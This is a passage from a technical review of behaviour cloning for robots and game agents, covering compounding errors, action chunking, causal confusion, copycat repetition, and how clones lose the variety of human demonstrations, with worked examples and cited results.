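Many robot policies predict a block of actions at a time, called an *action chunk*, and carry out several of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why this can stop errors from growing. During a chunk, the clone doesn't react to its own deviation, so it can't increase the deviation with a bad reaction. If the system is stable, the deviation meanwhile shrinks by itself.

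They prove that in a stable system, with long enough chunks of actions, the total error over a task is at most a constant times the clone's error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only slowly as the system becomes less stable. The clone has to carry out the chunk without using new observations, because predicting several actions and using only the first does not guarantee this limit. In tests on the simulated frame-and-wrench task that Mandlekar and colleagues used, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised success rates sharply, while the number of actions predicted made much less difference.

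Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a separate fast controller moves it there and corrects small disturbances. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise during only some of the demonstrations and recording the action the demonstrator intended rather than the disturbed one. Under their assumptions, which include a demonstrator who can recover from small disturbances, this prevents runaway errors without consulting the demonstrator again. On one simulated robot, plain random noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger or DART.

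Chunks can make a cloned agent slow to react to a partner. If a cloned cook commits to two seconds of walking just as Ben enters the gap, it won't react to him until the two seconds are over.

### Why the results are compatible

The theorems measure different errors under different assumptions:

| Result | Error measured | Main assumptions | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Probability of a different action in the demonstrator's states | Mistakes may be impossible to undo | At most T²ε |
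| Ross and colleagues | Probability of a different action in the clone's states | One mistake costs at most u | At most uTε |
| Foster and colleagues | Probability of any different action in a whole trajectory | A consistent demonstrator whom the policy can match exactly; shared parameters | At most a multiple of R/n |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Size of the difference between actions | Continuous actions, a smooth policy and a specially constructed stable system | Grows at least like 1.05^T, up to a ceiling |
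| Zhang and colleagues | Size of the difference between actions | Continuous actions, a stable system and long enough chunks | At most a constant times the error on demonstrations |

The quadratic bound remains true for a fixed ε, but Foster and colleagues show that more demonstrations can reduce the probability of any mistake faster than the older analysis implied. Their guarantee requires that the clone can learn to match the demonstrator exactly. This is reasonable when the actions are words or game buttons, but not when a consistent demonstrator chooses steering angles. The simulated walker has continuous actions but did no worse on longer tasks. This doesn't conflict with the exponential results, which concern the worst problems that Simchowitz and colleagues could construct.

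### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Recent robot systems reduce drift by practising. π∗0.6 is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It sends 50 commands a second, so making an espresso in the full 200 seconds allowed takes 10,000 commands.

Amin and colleagues first trained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then attempted the task, sometimes with a person ready to take over, and people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. From all these recordings, a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure. Actions that improved the predicted outcome by enough were labelled "Advantage: positive", as were all human corrections. Other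 actions were labelled "Advantage: negative". The researchers then trained the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot worked by itself, they fixed the label at "positive".

This practice more than doubled the robot's successful completions per hour when it made espresso or folded varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. One round of practice often improved results significantly. But the method counts every extra step against an action, so it favours speed over acting like a person. Ana's pause at the gap, for example, might well be labelled negative.

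Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, left the clone unchanged and trained a separate network, a *Q-function*, to score its proposed actions. Their method, Q-Planning, samples 32 or 64 possible action chunks from the clone. The Q-function estimates how likely each chunk is to lead to success and how soon. The robot then carries out an average of the chunks, weighted towards those with higher scores. After each round of attempts, they train the Q-function further. It can learn from failures as well as successes, whereas a clone trained on failures would copy them.

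They tested this on a real two-armed robot with 100 demonstrations and five rounds of 20 attempts. The table gives success rates:

| Method | Stacking cups | Putting a card in a wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 40% | 25% |
| Q-Planning before practice | 65% | 40% |
| Q-Planning after five rounds | 90% | 80% |
| Clone retrained on its successes only | 55% | 30% |

Scoring the clone's proposals produced about half of the improvement in stacking cups, before the robot had practised. In LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, the clone succeeded 90% of the time. Scoring raised this to 93%, and ten rounds of practice raised it to 99%.

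The averaging could cause trouble where people act in several distinct ways, as with the two routes round the counter. With the settings Giridhar and colleagues used, no chunk can receive more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the robot's movement is close to a plain average of the proposals. Averaging evidently wasn't a serious problem on their tasks.

Q-Planning also needs someone to label each real attempt as a success or a failure, and it can only improve on behaviour the clone sometimes produces. If the clone never gets the card into the wallet, the Q-function has no successful robot attempts to learn from.

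## Why clones repeat actions and miss the reasons for them

People usually keep doing what they were just doing, so their previous action predicts the next one very well. A clone that relies on the previous action can closely match held-out recordings, yet keep repeating the same action in a rollout after the situation has changed.

### Why repetition scores well

Suppose a driver is recorded for 1,000 steps, either brakes or accelerates at each one, and switches between the two at 20 of them. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right at the other 980 steps, so it is 98% accurate. Its 20 errors are at the steps where the driver reacted to something, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian. When this policy drives by itself, it keeps repeating its first action, whatever happens on the road.

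The training objective also favours repetition. A policy that gives probability 0.98 to the previous action and 0.02 to the other has a total log-probability of about −98 over the whole recording. Another policy ignores the previous action and uses the camera image. It picks the right action 97% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.97. Its total is worse, at about −135, although this policy would drive far better.

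About 78 of the 98 points that the repeating policy loses come from the 20 switches. A policy that used both the previous action and the image could therefore score better than one that used only one of them, but it would have only 20 examples from which to learn what makes the driver switch. Recording more often makes this imbalance worse. At twice the rate, the same drive has 2,000 steps and still only 20 switches, so repetition is 99% accurate.

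If the repeating policy chose actions at random according to its predicted probabilities, it would switch actions about once every 50 steps, as often as the driver did, but the timing would still be unrelated to the traffic.

### How the error sustains itself

In the recordings, the driver chose each action by looking at the road, so the previous action contains information about the road. When the clone drives, the previous action is its own, so one mistake makes the same mistake more likely at the next step.

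Suppose the driver brakes through 100 steps of red light and accelerates at the first step of green. The recording has only one step in which the light is green and the previous action was "brake". A clone that relies mostly on the previous action will probably brake at that step. The light and the previous action are the same at the next step, so it brakes again. If it always takes the most probable action and nothing else in its input changes, it never starts moving. A clone with a longer memory soon has a history of braking at a green light for several seconds, which no driver did, so distribution shift adds to the problem.

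Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal this, because the test supplies the person's own previous action at every step. Missing the green light counts as one error in the test, but on the road it can leave the car stuck.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a more general problem, which is that a clone may rely on something that accompanies a person's action instead of on its cause. In the paper's example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One clone is trained on images of the windscreen and dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the clone trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The clone that sees the dashboard doesn't, because it has learned to brake only when the light is on, and the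 light comes on only after it brakes.

This kind of shortcut often works for an image classifier. If most cows stand on grass in both the training photographs and later ones, grass remains a useful clue. The brake light stops being useful when the clone drives, because the clone's own actions now control it.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar (a car that must rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same computer-generated demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, they printed the previous action as a small number on the screen. Clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted held-out actions better but earned a lower reward.

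They also pointed to a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 compared with 269), had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Not everyone accepts the causal explanation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that attributed such failures to distribution shift driven by feedback. The two accounts seem largely compatible, because the clone relies on the wrong clue and its own actions then make that clue misleading.

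### Finding the cause by intervention

Recordings alone often can't show which clue the driver used. One way to find out would be to switch the brake light on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues built a method on this idea of intervening:

1. Treat each of the clone's n inputs as either a cause of the action or irrelevant, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations.
2. Train one network to work with any combination, by hiding a random set of inputs at each training step and indicating which ones are hidden.
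3. Run the policy with different sets hidden and record the total reward of each run.
4. Use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps, and try the promising combinations more often.
5. Keep the combination with the best estimated result.

The regression is necessary because even 30 inputs have more than a billion possible combinations. Another version uses a demonstrator instead of rewards. It finds states where the differently masked policies disagree, asks the demonstrator what to do there, and keeps the combination of inputs that best predicts the answers.

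On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. Adversarial imitation took about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. When the method used a demonstrator's answers instead of trial runs, it earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer questions, though the answers didn't help in the Atari games.

The method assumes that each input describes one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with a demonstrator. The researchers also added the misleading input themselves in every test of the method, whereas a real camera image may contain many misleading clues that nobody has identified. Trying out wrong combinations in a real car could also be dangerous.

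### Inertia and copycats

Driving researchers call a version of this problem *inertia*. Codevilla (2019) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that clones could perform complex manoeuvres even in unfamiliar environments, but had trouble with moving objects and lacked a causal model. A clone that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. For example, if a driver waits at a red light for 300 recorded steps and then moves off, predicting "stay" whenever the speed is zero is correct at 299 of them. This can happen even when the previous action isn't an input, because the speed largely reveals it.

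Two successive camera images can also reveal the demonstrator's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the clone's tendency to repeat that action the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expected it wherever a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly related and the clone can easily recover past actions from its inputs.

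They tested this on six simulated robots, with demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. The clones received joint positions but not speeds, so they needed a second frame to work out how the robot was moving. The researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. Its error was about 3 to 38 times smaller on the clones' actions than on the demonstrators', which means the clones were much more repetitive. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some clones controlling another robot never started to move.

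Their remedy divides the clone into an encoder, which summarises the two frames, and a decoder, which turns the summary into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the demonstrator's previous action from the summary, while the encoder learns to make this prediction difficult. The previous and next actions are usually similar, so removing everything about the previous one would also remove much of what the clone needs to choose the next. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the encoder learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the next one doesn't already contain. Training also penalises unnecessary detail in the summary.

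The table gives average rewards, where higher is better:

| Simulated robot | Clone with one frame | Clone with two frames | Two frames and the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

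Even without the remedy, the second frame helped in five of the six tasks, though the clones used the extra information badly. On Hopper, adding the adversary alone made the error on held-out actions about ten times larger but more than doubled the reward. The remedy's gains were not significant when the clones worked from images, as most robots and self-driving cars do.

### Using the past too little

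Newer robot policies can have the opposite problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, often failed to learn how future actions depend on past ones. That matters when the current image isn't enough to choose the next action, as with Ana's hesitation at the stove.

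Their method, past-token prediction, trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so it has to retain information about what it did. They also first trained the image-processing part of the policy on short histories, then stored its output and trained the rest on long histories. Across four real and six simulated tasks, the full method tripled the performance of policies with long histories and made training more than ten times faster.

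A later paper, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), found that past-token prediction didn't always produce a successful policy. Keeping the image-processing part fixed helped policies succeed with or without past-token prediction. Torne and colleagues had regarded this step as a way to save computing time. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different network designs.

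### Does scale solve causal confusion?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* that larger models and more varied data may be a practical solution. They started with a toy version of the brake-light problem, in which the inputs are whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on at the previous step, and three random numbers. The right policy brakes only for obstacles, but obstacles last several steps, so the brake light is also a good predictor of braking. Networks with at least one non-linear layer eventually learned approximately the right policy, and deeper ones learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule could solve the problem.

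More data can help here because some recorded steps show that the driver responds to the obstacle and not to the light. The driver brakes with the light off at the first step of each obstacle, and releases the brake with the light on at the first step after it. More recordings give a clone more of these steps to learn from.

Yue and colleagues then trained clones with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing video games. They measured causality by replacing some of the images in a clone's input with images from other scenes of the same game, leaving the past actions unchanged, and recording how much the clone's predictions changed. This score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

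The score shows that the larger clones depended less on past actions alone. But it measures only whether a clone uses the images, not whether it uses the right part of them. A clone that braked because of a dashboard light in the image could score very well. The score also kept rising after the clones began to overfit and their predictions on new recordings got worse.

Performance in the games was mixed. In a simple shooting game, the score rose from 24 for the smallest model to 37 for the largest. In a hovercraft race, lap times showed no clear trend, at 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds for the four models in order of size. In a maze from the shooting game Quake, the clones consistently failed to press all three buttons needed to open a door. A written instruction to press the red button raised their success rate substantially. Button presses take up very little of a recording, even when the rest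 of the game depends on them.

More data won't clear up some kinds of confusion about why a demonstrator acted. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that cloning can fail when the demonstrator and the clone receive different information, or when hidden causes affect the recorded behaviour. If Ben nods to let Ana through and the recorder doesn't capture nods, more recordings of the same kind won't show why she went.

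The training target can also create a shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* considers a network that learns to correct an existing robot policy. Its target is the operator's action minus the policy's action, and the policy's action is also one of its inputs. The network can therefore get part of the target exactly right by copying that input with its sign flipped. More data does not remove this shortcut, because it is a correct solution to the prediction problem.

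Instructions can become redundant in a similar way. Once a robot arm is halfway to a cup, its position predicts the next movement, so the instruction adds little to the clone's prediction. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) shows that instructions lose influence as a task progresses, and proves that static imitation can't detect this. The effect matters most when someone changes the instruction partway through the task.

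### Copying a movement and copying its aim

A clone can respond to the right objects and still miss what the person was trying to achieve. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested this by showing robots a video of a person doing a task, then asking them to do it in a scene that differed from the video by varying amounts. In one example, the person makes tea by steeping a tea bag. The last column gives average success rates for four models on real robots, on tasks that were absent from their main training, after further training on ten robot demonstrations of each:

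| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot should reproduce | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects in the same places | The movement | 42% |
| L1 | The tea bag is in a different place | The final state of the objects | 42% |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves replace the tea bag | The task of making tea | 39% |
| L3 | Only matcha powder is available, which needs mixing | The purpose, a hot drink | 29% |

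Much of the drop at L3 comes from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% at L2 to 29%. The average for the other three fell only from 33% to 29%. In simulation, L2 was harder than L3, partly because the L2 scenes also required the robot to use its other arm. So the evidence for a sharp barrier at L3 is suggestive, but it depends a lot on the model and setting.

Without the ten extra demonstrations, none of the nine models averaged more than 13% success on new tasks across the four levels in simulation. XSkill reached 29% on real robots. These low rates mostly reflect the difficulty of learning a new task from a video, since L3 was no harder than L0 on real robots in this condition.

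Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models were using the video by showing them, in simulation, a video of a different task while leaving the robot's scene unchanged. One version of ACT completed the scene's original task 81% of the time with the correct video and still did so 30% of the time with an unrelated one, because it had partly learned which task goes with which scene. A version of Diffusion Policy fell from 67% to zero, so it depended much more on the video.

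### Which habits a clone should keep

People repeat some actions, and a faithful clone should too. Yue and colleagues could have prevented their clones from copying past actions by leaving those actions out of the input. They included past actions because the clones then held keys down for several frames before switching, as people do, and played in a more human-like way.

Wen and colleagues' predictability test can help distinguish the demonstrator's habits from those added by training. If a clone's actions are much easier to predict from its earlier actions than the demonstrator's are, training has probably added repetition. The test can also show when a remedy goes too far. On Walker2d, the prediction error was 0.025 for the demonstrator, 0.005 for the ordinary clone and 0.031 for the clone with the remedy, so the remedy made the clone less repetitive than the demonstrator. On Hopper,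 the clone with the remedy was still more repetitive than the demonstrator.

The policy that switches at random every 50 steps shows that matching the overall amount of repetition isn't enough. An evaluation also has to compare what the person and the clone do after the same event. If a driver usually takes a second to move off when the light turns green, the clone should take about a second too. The same comparison would help with clones of players of the cooking game Overcooked, because these clones can get stuck where a person would only pause.

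*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a case where a real habit and a training error occur together. An operator taught robots to pack a fast-food order. Every demonstration started with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the scene, the robots lost track of which steps were complete. A faithful clone should keep the operator's habit of packing a burger first, but the failure to track completed steps came from training.

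## How the variety of human behaviour is lost

People often split between distinct ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Researchers call each way a *mode*. A clone can lose modes during training or when it picks its actions. It can also keep every mode in the right proportion and still not behave like any individual person.

### Averaging two good actions into a bad one

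Suppose half of all drivers steer −1 (left) round an obstacle and half steer +1 (right). A clone trained on squared error has to output a single number, a. Its average loss is ½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1, which is lowest at a = 0, where the clone hits the obstacle. Always steering left gives a loss of 2, twice that of the collision, because it matches half the drivers exactly but is off by 2 for the rest. If 60% of drivers go left, the output with the lowest loss is −0.2, which may still cause a collision.

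More recordings don't help. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the lowest achievable loss into the variance within each mode and the variance between modes. If drivers who choose the same side also differ from one another, with a variance of 0.01, the lowest achievable loss is 1.01. The gap between left and right accounts for 1 of that, and no single output can reduce it.

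Predicting a bell curve (a Gaussian) instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) notes that fitting a Gaussian of fixed width by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising squared error. Training can adjust the width too, but as *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, the centre is still the average. In the example, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so 38% of its actions fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where nobody steered.

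This happens in real networks. *ABC* (2022) trained a clone on actions clustered around −1 and 1, and it output −0.07, close to the midpoint. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested plain regression on four simulated navigation tasks with between two and 16 routes, and on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways, and regression never succeeded at any of these tasks.

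Losing variety does less harm when people rarely act differently in the same situation. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested clones on real roads. In a small test, with three runs past each of three side roads, a regression clone swerved towards the side road 89% of the time, compared with 33% for a clone that predicted a mixture of several bell curves. But the mixture clone didn't need fewer interventions overall, because little of the drive offered a choice of direction.

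The demonstrations in many robotics benchmarks also contain little variety. Datres and colleagues estimated that those in five popular simulated benchmarks have only 1.0 to 1.2 modes, or distinct ways of acting, per situation, and plain regression remained competitive on these benchmarks. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) also found that the ability to represent several modes doesn't explain why policies that have it succeed on common benchmarks. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a clone has kept the variety in its demonstrators' behaviour.

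### Why maximum likelihood tolerates bad actions

Averaging is an example of a more general property of maximum likelihood. As described earlier, behavioural cloning minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people and the clone. This divergence has two directions. Writing p(a) for the probability that a person takes action a, and π(a) for the clone's probability, they are:

- forward: the sum over all actions of p(a) log[p(a)/π(a)]
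- reverse: the sum over all actions of π(a) log[π(a)/p(a)]

Cloning minimises the forward KL divergence, which is infinite if the clone never does something that people sometimes do. Actions that people never take are penalised only because they leave less probability for the actions people do take. The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the clone ever does something that people never do, but it can stay small if the clone leaves out a whole mode of human behaviour.

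Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, illustrate this with a problem that has three actions, which we can call left, right and straight ahead. The demonstrator goes left or right with equal probability, and the learner has only three policies to choose from. If the third policy goes straight ahead 90% of the time, the divergences are as follows:

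| Available policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 |
| Always right | infinite | 0.69 |
| Left 5%, right 5%, straight ahead 90% | 2.30 | infinite |

Maximum likelihood selects the policy that nearly always crashes, while the reverse direction selects one of the two safe routes and drops the other.

If the learner could also choose a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time, both divergences would be zero for that policy, so minimising either one would select it. The direction of the divergence therefore matters when no available policy matches people exactly. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that very flexible models may reduce the difference between the two objectives, though they can still perform differently in practice.

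Ke and colleagues recommend the reverse direction for tasks where any one good route will do. This direction is harder to minimise, because it requires knowing how likely a person was to take each of the clone's actions, and the recordings contain only actions that people took. Their evidence about multiple modes comes from very small problems (the three actions and a 3-by-3 grid). In their larger simulated robot tests, the demonstrators had only one mode.

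### Always taking the likeliest action

A clone that has learned the right proportions can still fail to reproduce them when it acts. If it always takes the most probable action, the cook's 60/40 split at the counter becomes 100/0. Lowering the *temperature*, τ, has a milder effect. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the split stays at 60/40, at τ = 0.5 it becomes 69/31, and at τ = 0.1 it becomes 98/2.

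The effect is larger over a series of choices. Suppose people make ten unrelated decisions, each with a 60/40 split. The clone makes the more popular choice all ten times, but only about 0.6% of people (0.6¹⁰) do.

### Collapse during training

Variety can also disappear in policies designed to preserve it. Diffusion policies turn random noise into actions, so different noise should lead to different ways of doing a task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* with a robot that has to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, which it can do equally well clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, so both directions were equally common in the data.

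Ten policies that differed only in their random seeds each collapsed to one direction. On average, a policy used its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. The preferred direction varied from seed to seed.

The researchers' explanation begins with training, which mixes a demonstrated action with random noise and teaches the network to recover the action. Robot actions have few dimensions, so clockwise and anticlockwise pushes look very similar under heavy noise, and the best guess lies between them. As the noise decreases, the network should start to tell them apart. The researchers calculated what an ideal network would do with the same demonstrations, and it produced both directions about equally. At the noise level where the directions begin to separate, the trained networks responded to the difference between them only 5.6%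 as strongly as the ideal network did. Small chance effects in training could then make nearly every run go the same way.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by matching each action with similar noise during training, which raised the share of the less common direction from 2.4% to about 35%. Another option might be to use several clones with different seeds. Together they would probably show both directions, but the proportions would depend on chance rather than on what people prefer.

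### When a policy ignores its latent variable

Some policies have an extra input, called a *latent variable* and written z, for something the recordings don't show, such as which side a driver intends to take. During training, one network (the encoder) takes the recorded action and outputs z, and another (the decoder) predicts the action from z and the state. When the clone acts alone, it has no recorded action to encode, so it draws z at random from a distribution called the *prior*. To keep the encoder's distribution of z close to the prior, training adds a penalty, the KL divergence between the two distributions multiplied by a constant β.

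This penalty can make z useless. In the obstacle example, a z that distinguishes left from right reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. But distinguishing two equally common modes takes log 2, or about 0.69, nats of information, so the penalty is at least 0.69β. Using z therefore lowers the total loss only if β is below about 1.44. With β = 10, the clone gets a lower training loss by ignoring z and steering into the obstacle.

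Datres and colleagues prove a more general limit: the information z carries about the action can't exceed a constant divided by β. In their experiments, success fell towards zero as β rose. They add that ACT, one of the robot policies described earlier, has a default of β = 10, which probably produces policies with only one mode. The threshold depends on how the rest of the loss is scaled, so 1.44 doesn't apply directly to ACT. If β is very small, however, the clone may draw values of z that the decoder never learned to use.

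A flexible decoder can also make z redundant. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes how models with such decoders often learn to ignore their latent variables, a problem called *posterior collapse*. For example, if the decoder's input includes a cook's last few steps, those steps already show which way the cook is going round the counter. Then z helps predict only the first step or two, so training does little to make the decoder use it.

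Success rates may not show that a policy has collapsed to a single mode. In the tissue-grasping experiment, one latent-variable policy did so and still succeeded 85% of the time.

### Behaviour that is rare in the recordings

Suppose one person in a hundred does a task in an unusual way. A set of 100 demonstrations, each from a different person, has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Even if the set contains one or two examples, the clone has to learn a whole sequence of unusual states and actions from them.

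The training objective also gives little weight to rare actions. If people take an action 1% of the time and the clone takes it 0.1% of the time, the expected log-probability falls by only 0.014 per decision. It falls by more, 0.020, if the clone splits two actions 50/50 when people split them 60/40. A clone can therefore almost never show a rare behaviour and still predict held-out recordings very well. This matters for conventions that few people share, such as unusual signals in the card game Hanabi.

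Some evidence from robotics suggests that policies fail more often on tasks that are rare in their training data. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) compared a policy trained on equal numbers of demonstrations of ten tasks with one trained on very unequal numbers. On the rarer tasks, the policy trained on unequal numbers was four times as likely to fail while approaching the object and 1.6 times as likely to fail during the rest of the task. In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026), two robot models succeeded at the three rarest of ten tasks 11.3% and 19.0% of the time. The paper's training method raised these rates to only 23.5% and 21.6%.

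An unusual way of doing a common task may be even harder to preserve than a rare task, because a robot can be told to do the rare task, but its input may contain no cue to use the unusual method.

### Right at every step and wrong for every person

Now suppose half of all cooks always walk clockwise round a kitchen island, and the other half always walk anticlockwise. Each trip starts in the same place, and the recordings don't identify the cook. The best clone gives each direction a probability of 0.5. If it chooses independently on each of ten trips, the probability that it always goes the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. On average it changes direction 4.5 times, whereas a real cook never does. The clone reproduces the split between directions on each trip, but not each cook's consistency across trips.

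Checking how often the clone takes each action in each state wouldn't reveal this. Ke and colleagues prove that the mismatch in state-action frequencies is never larger than the mismatch in whole trajectories, but it can be much smaller. In this example, the forward KL divergence is zero for the frequencies and log 512, or about 6.2, for the sequences of ten trips.

Sometimes the problem goes away as the state changes. Within a single trip, a clone that has taken a few steps clockwise reaches a state that only clockwise walkers visited, and all of them continued clockwise. One random choice of direction therefore determines the whole trip. The problem remains when the clone returns to a state that both groups visit, as it does at the start of the next trip, or when the observation leaves out whatever distinguishes the groups.

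In *WarmPrior*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example of missing information. Six demonstrations pass two obstacles, three above and three below, but the clone observes only its horizontal position. A regression clone drives through the middle. A clone that represents both modes jumps between the upper and lower paths because it can't observe which one it is on. *IMLE Policy* (2025) calls this *mode-switching* and describes it as inherent to any model that captures several modes accurately.

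Pauses such as Ana's hesitation at the stove cause a similar problem. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes demonstrators who stop for several steps on reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. If everyone waits exactly ten steps, a clone without memory learns to wait with probability 10/11 at each step. It then waits ten steps on average, but exactly ten only 3.5% of the time, and 9% of the time it doesn't wait at all. Adding the time step to the clone's input would help if everyone paused at the same moment.

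Kang, Kim and colleagues found that the success rate on one version of the hammer hand-over task fell from 23.3% to 1.3% when the policy chose each action separately instead of in blocks of eight. They take this as evidence that robots need to act consistently over time.

Lazzati and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that carrying out actions in blocks helps mainly by committing a policy to one plan. On their version of the task, policies that chose one action at a time succeeded 3.3% of the time, and policies that used blocks succeeded 12.6% of the time. They then had the policy make a fresh prediction at every step, based on an observation from a random number of steps earlier. It never committed to a plan, yet it succeeded 12.1% of the time, nearly as often as with blocks. They conclude that blocks help mainly for other reasons, such as relying on earlier observations, in which less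 error has built up. However, their policies showed little variety to begin with, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when people split evenly between two plans.

Consistency matters more when the clone works with a partner. A partner who has watched a cook go clockwise nine times will probably step aside for a tenth clockwise trip, but a clone that samples its direction independently on each trip may go the other way and walk into them.

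### When less variety helps

Some of the variety in human behaviour consists of mistakes, and removing them can produce a clone that outperforms everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on online games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always selects the most likely move, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500.

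Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each blunder in a different one of three positions. Each player chooses well two-thirds of the time, as does a clone that samples at τ = 1, but a clone that always takes the most popular move is right in all three. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that sampling at τ = 1 can't beat the best contributor if all of them contribute equally in every position. In their experiments with the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching the top choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions.

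A vote removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If most players make the same blunder in a position, the clone will make it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and the researchers suggest this is because those players' moves were less varied. Lowering the temperature therefore corrects mistakes only when the training data is varied, even though it makes the clone's own play less varied.

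Differences in speed can also be unhelpful, because the same camera image is then paired with different blocks of actions, even when the path is the same. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* trained a separate network to predict the usual speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed the recordings to match, leaving the paths unchanged. This raised the average task score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from 2.5 times as much data in the first stage of training. But variety in tasks and scenes helped in the same study. With equal amounts of data, robots first trained on a broad sample of tasks scored 0.46, while those first trained on a narrower set chosen for its relevance scored 0.36.

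If the aim is to finish a task, it makes sense to remove individual mistakes and arbitrary differences in speed. Settling on one route is also reasonable, as long as that route stays open. A robot that only knows how to turn a block clockwise may fail if something is in the way on that side, so it's useful to keep the alternative even if the robot rarely uses it. The robot doesn't have to use each route as often as people do.

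A clone that stands in for people has to meet a stricter standard. A model of players rated below 1000 isn't a good substitute for one of them if it plays at 1500, because it no longer makes the blunders that a partner or opponent would need to handle. A group of clones has to reproduce the right mix of behaviour across the population, and each clone has to behave consistently, like one particular person.

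## Policies that can represent several ways of acting

A clone can reproduce the variety in its demonstrations only if its output can represent more than one action for the same situation. In the earlier example of drivers steering round an obstacle, half steer at −1 (left) and half at +1 (right). A policy trained by plain regression steers at 0 and crashes. Researchers have built several kinds of policy that can learn both routes from the same recordings.

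### Scoring actions with an energy function

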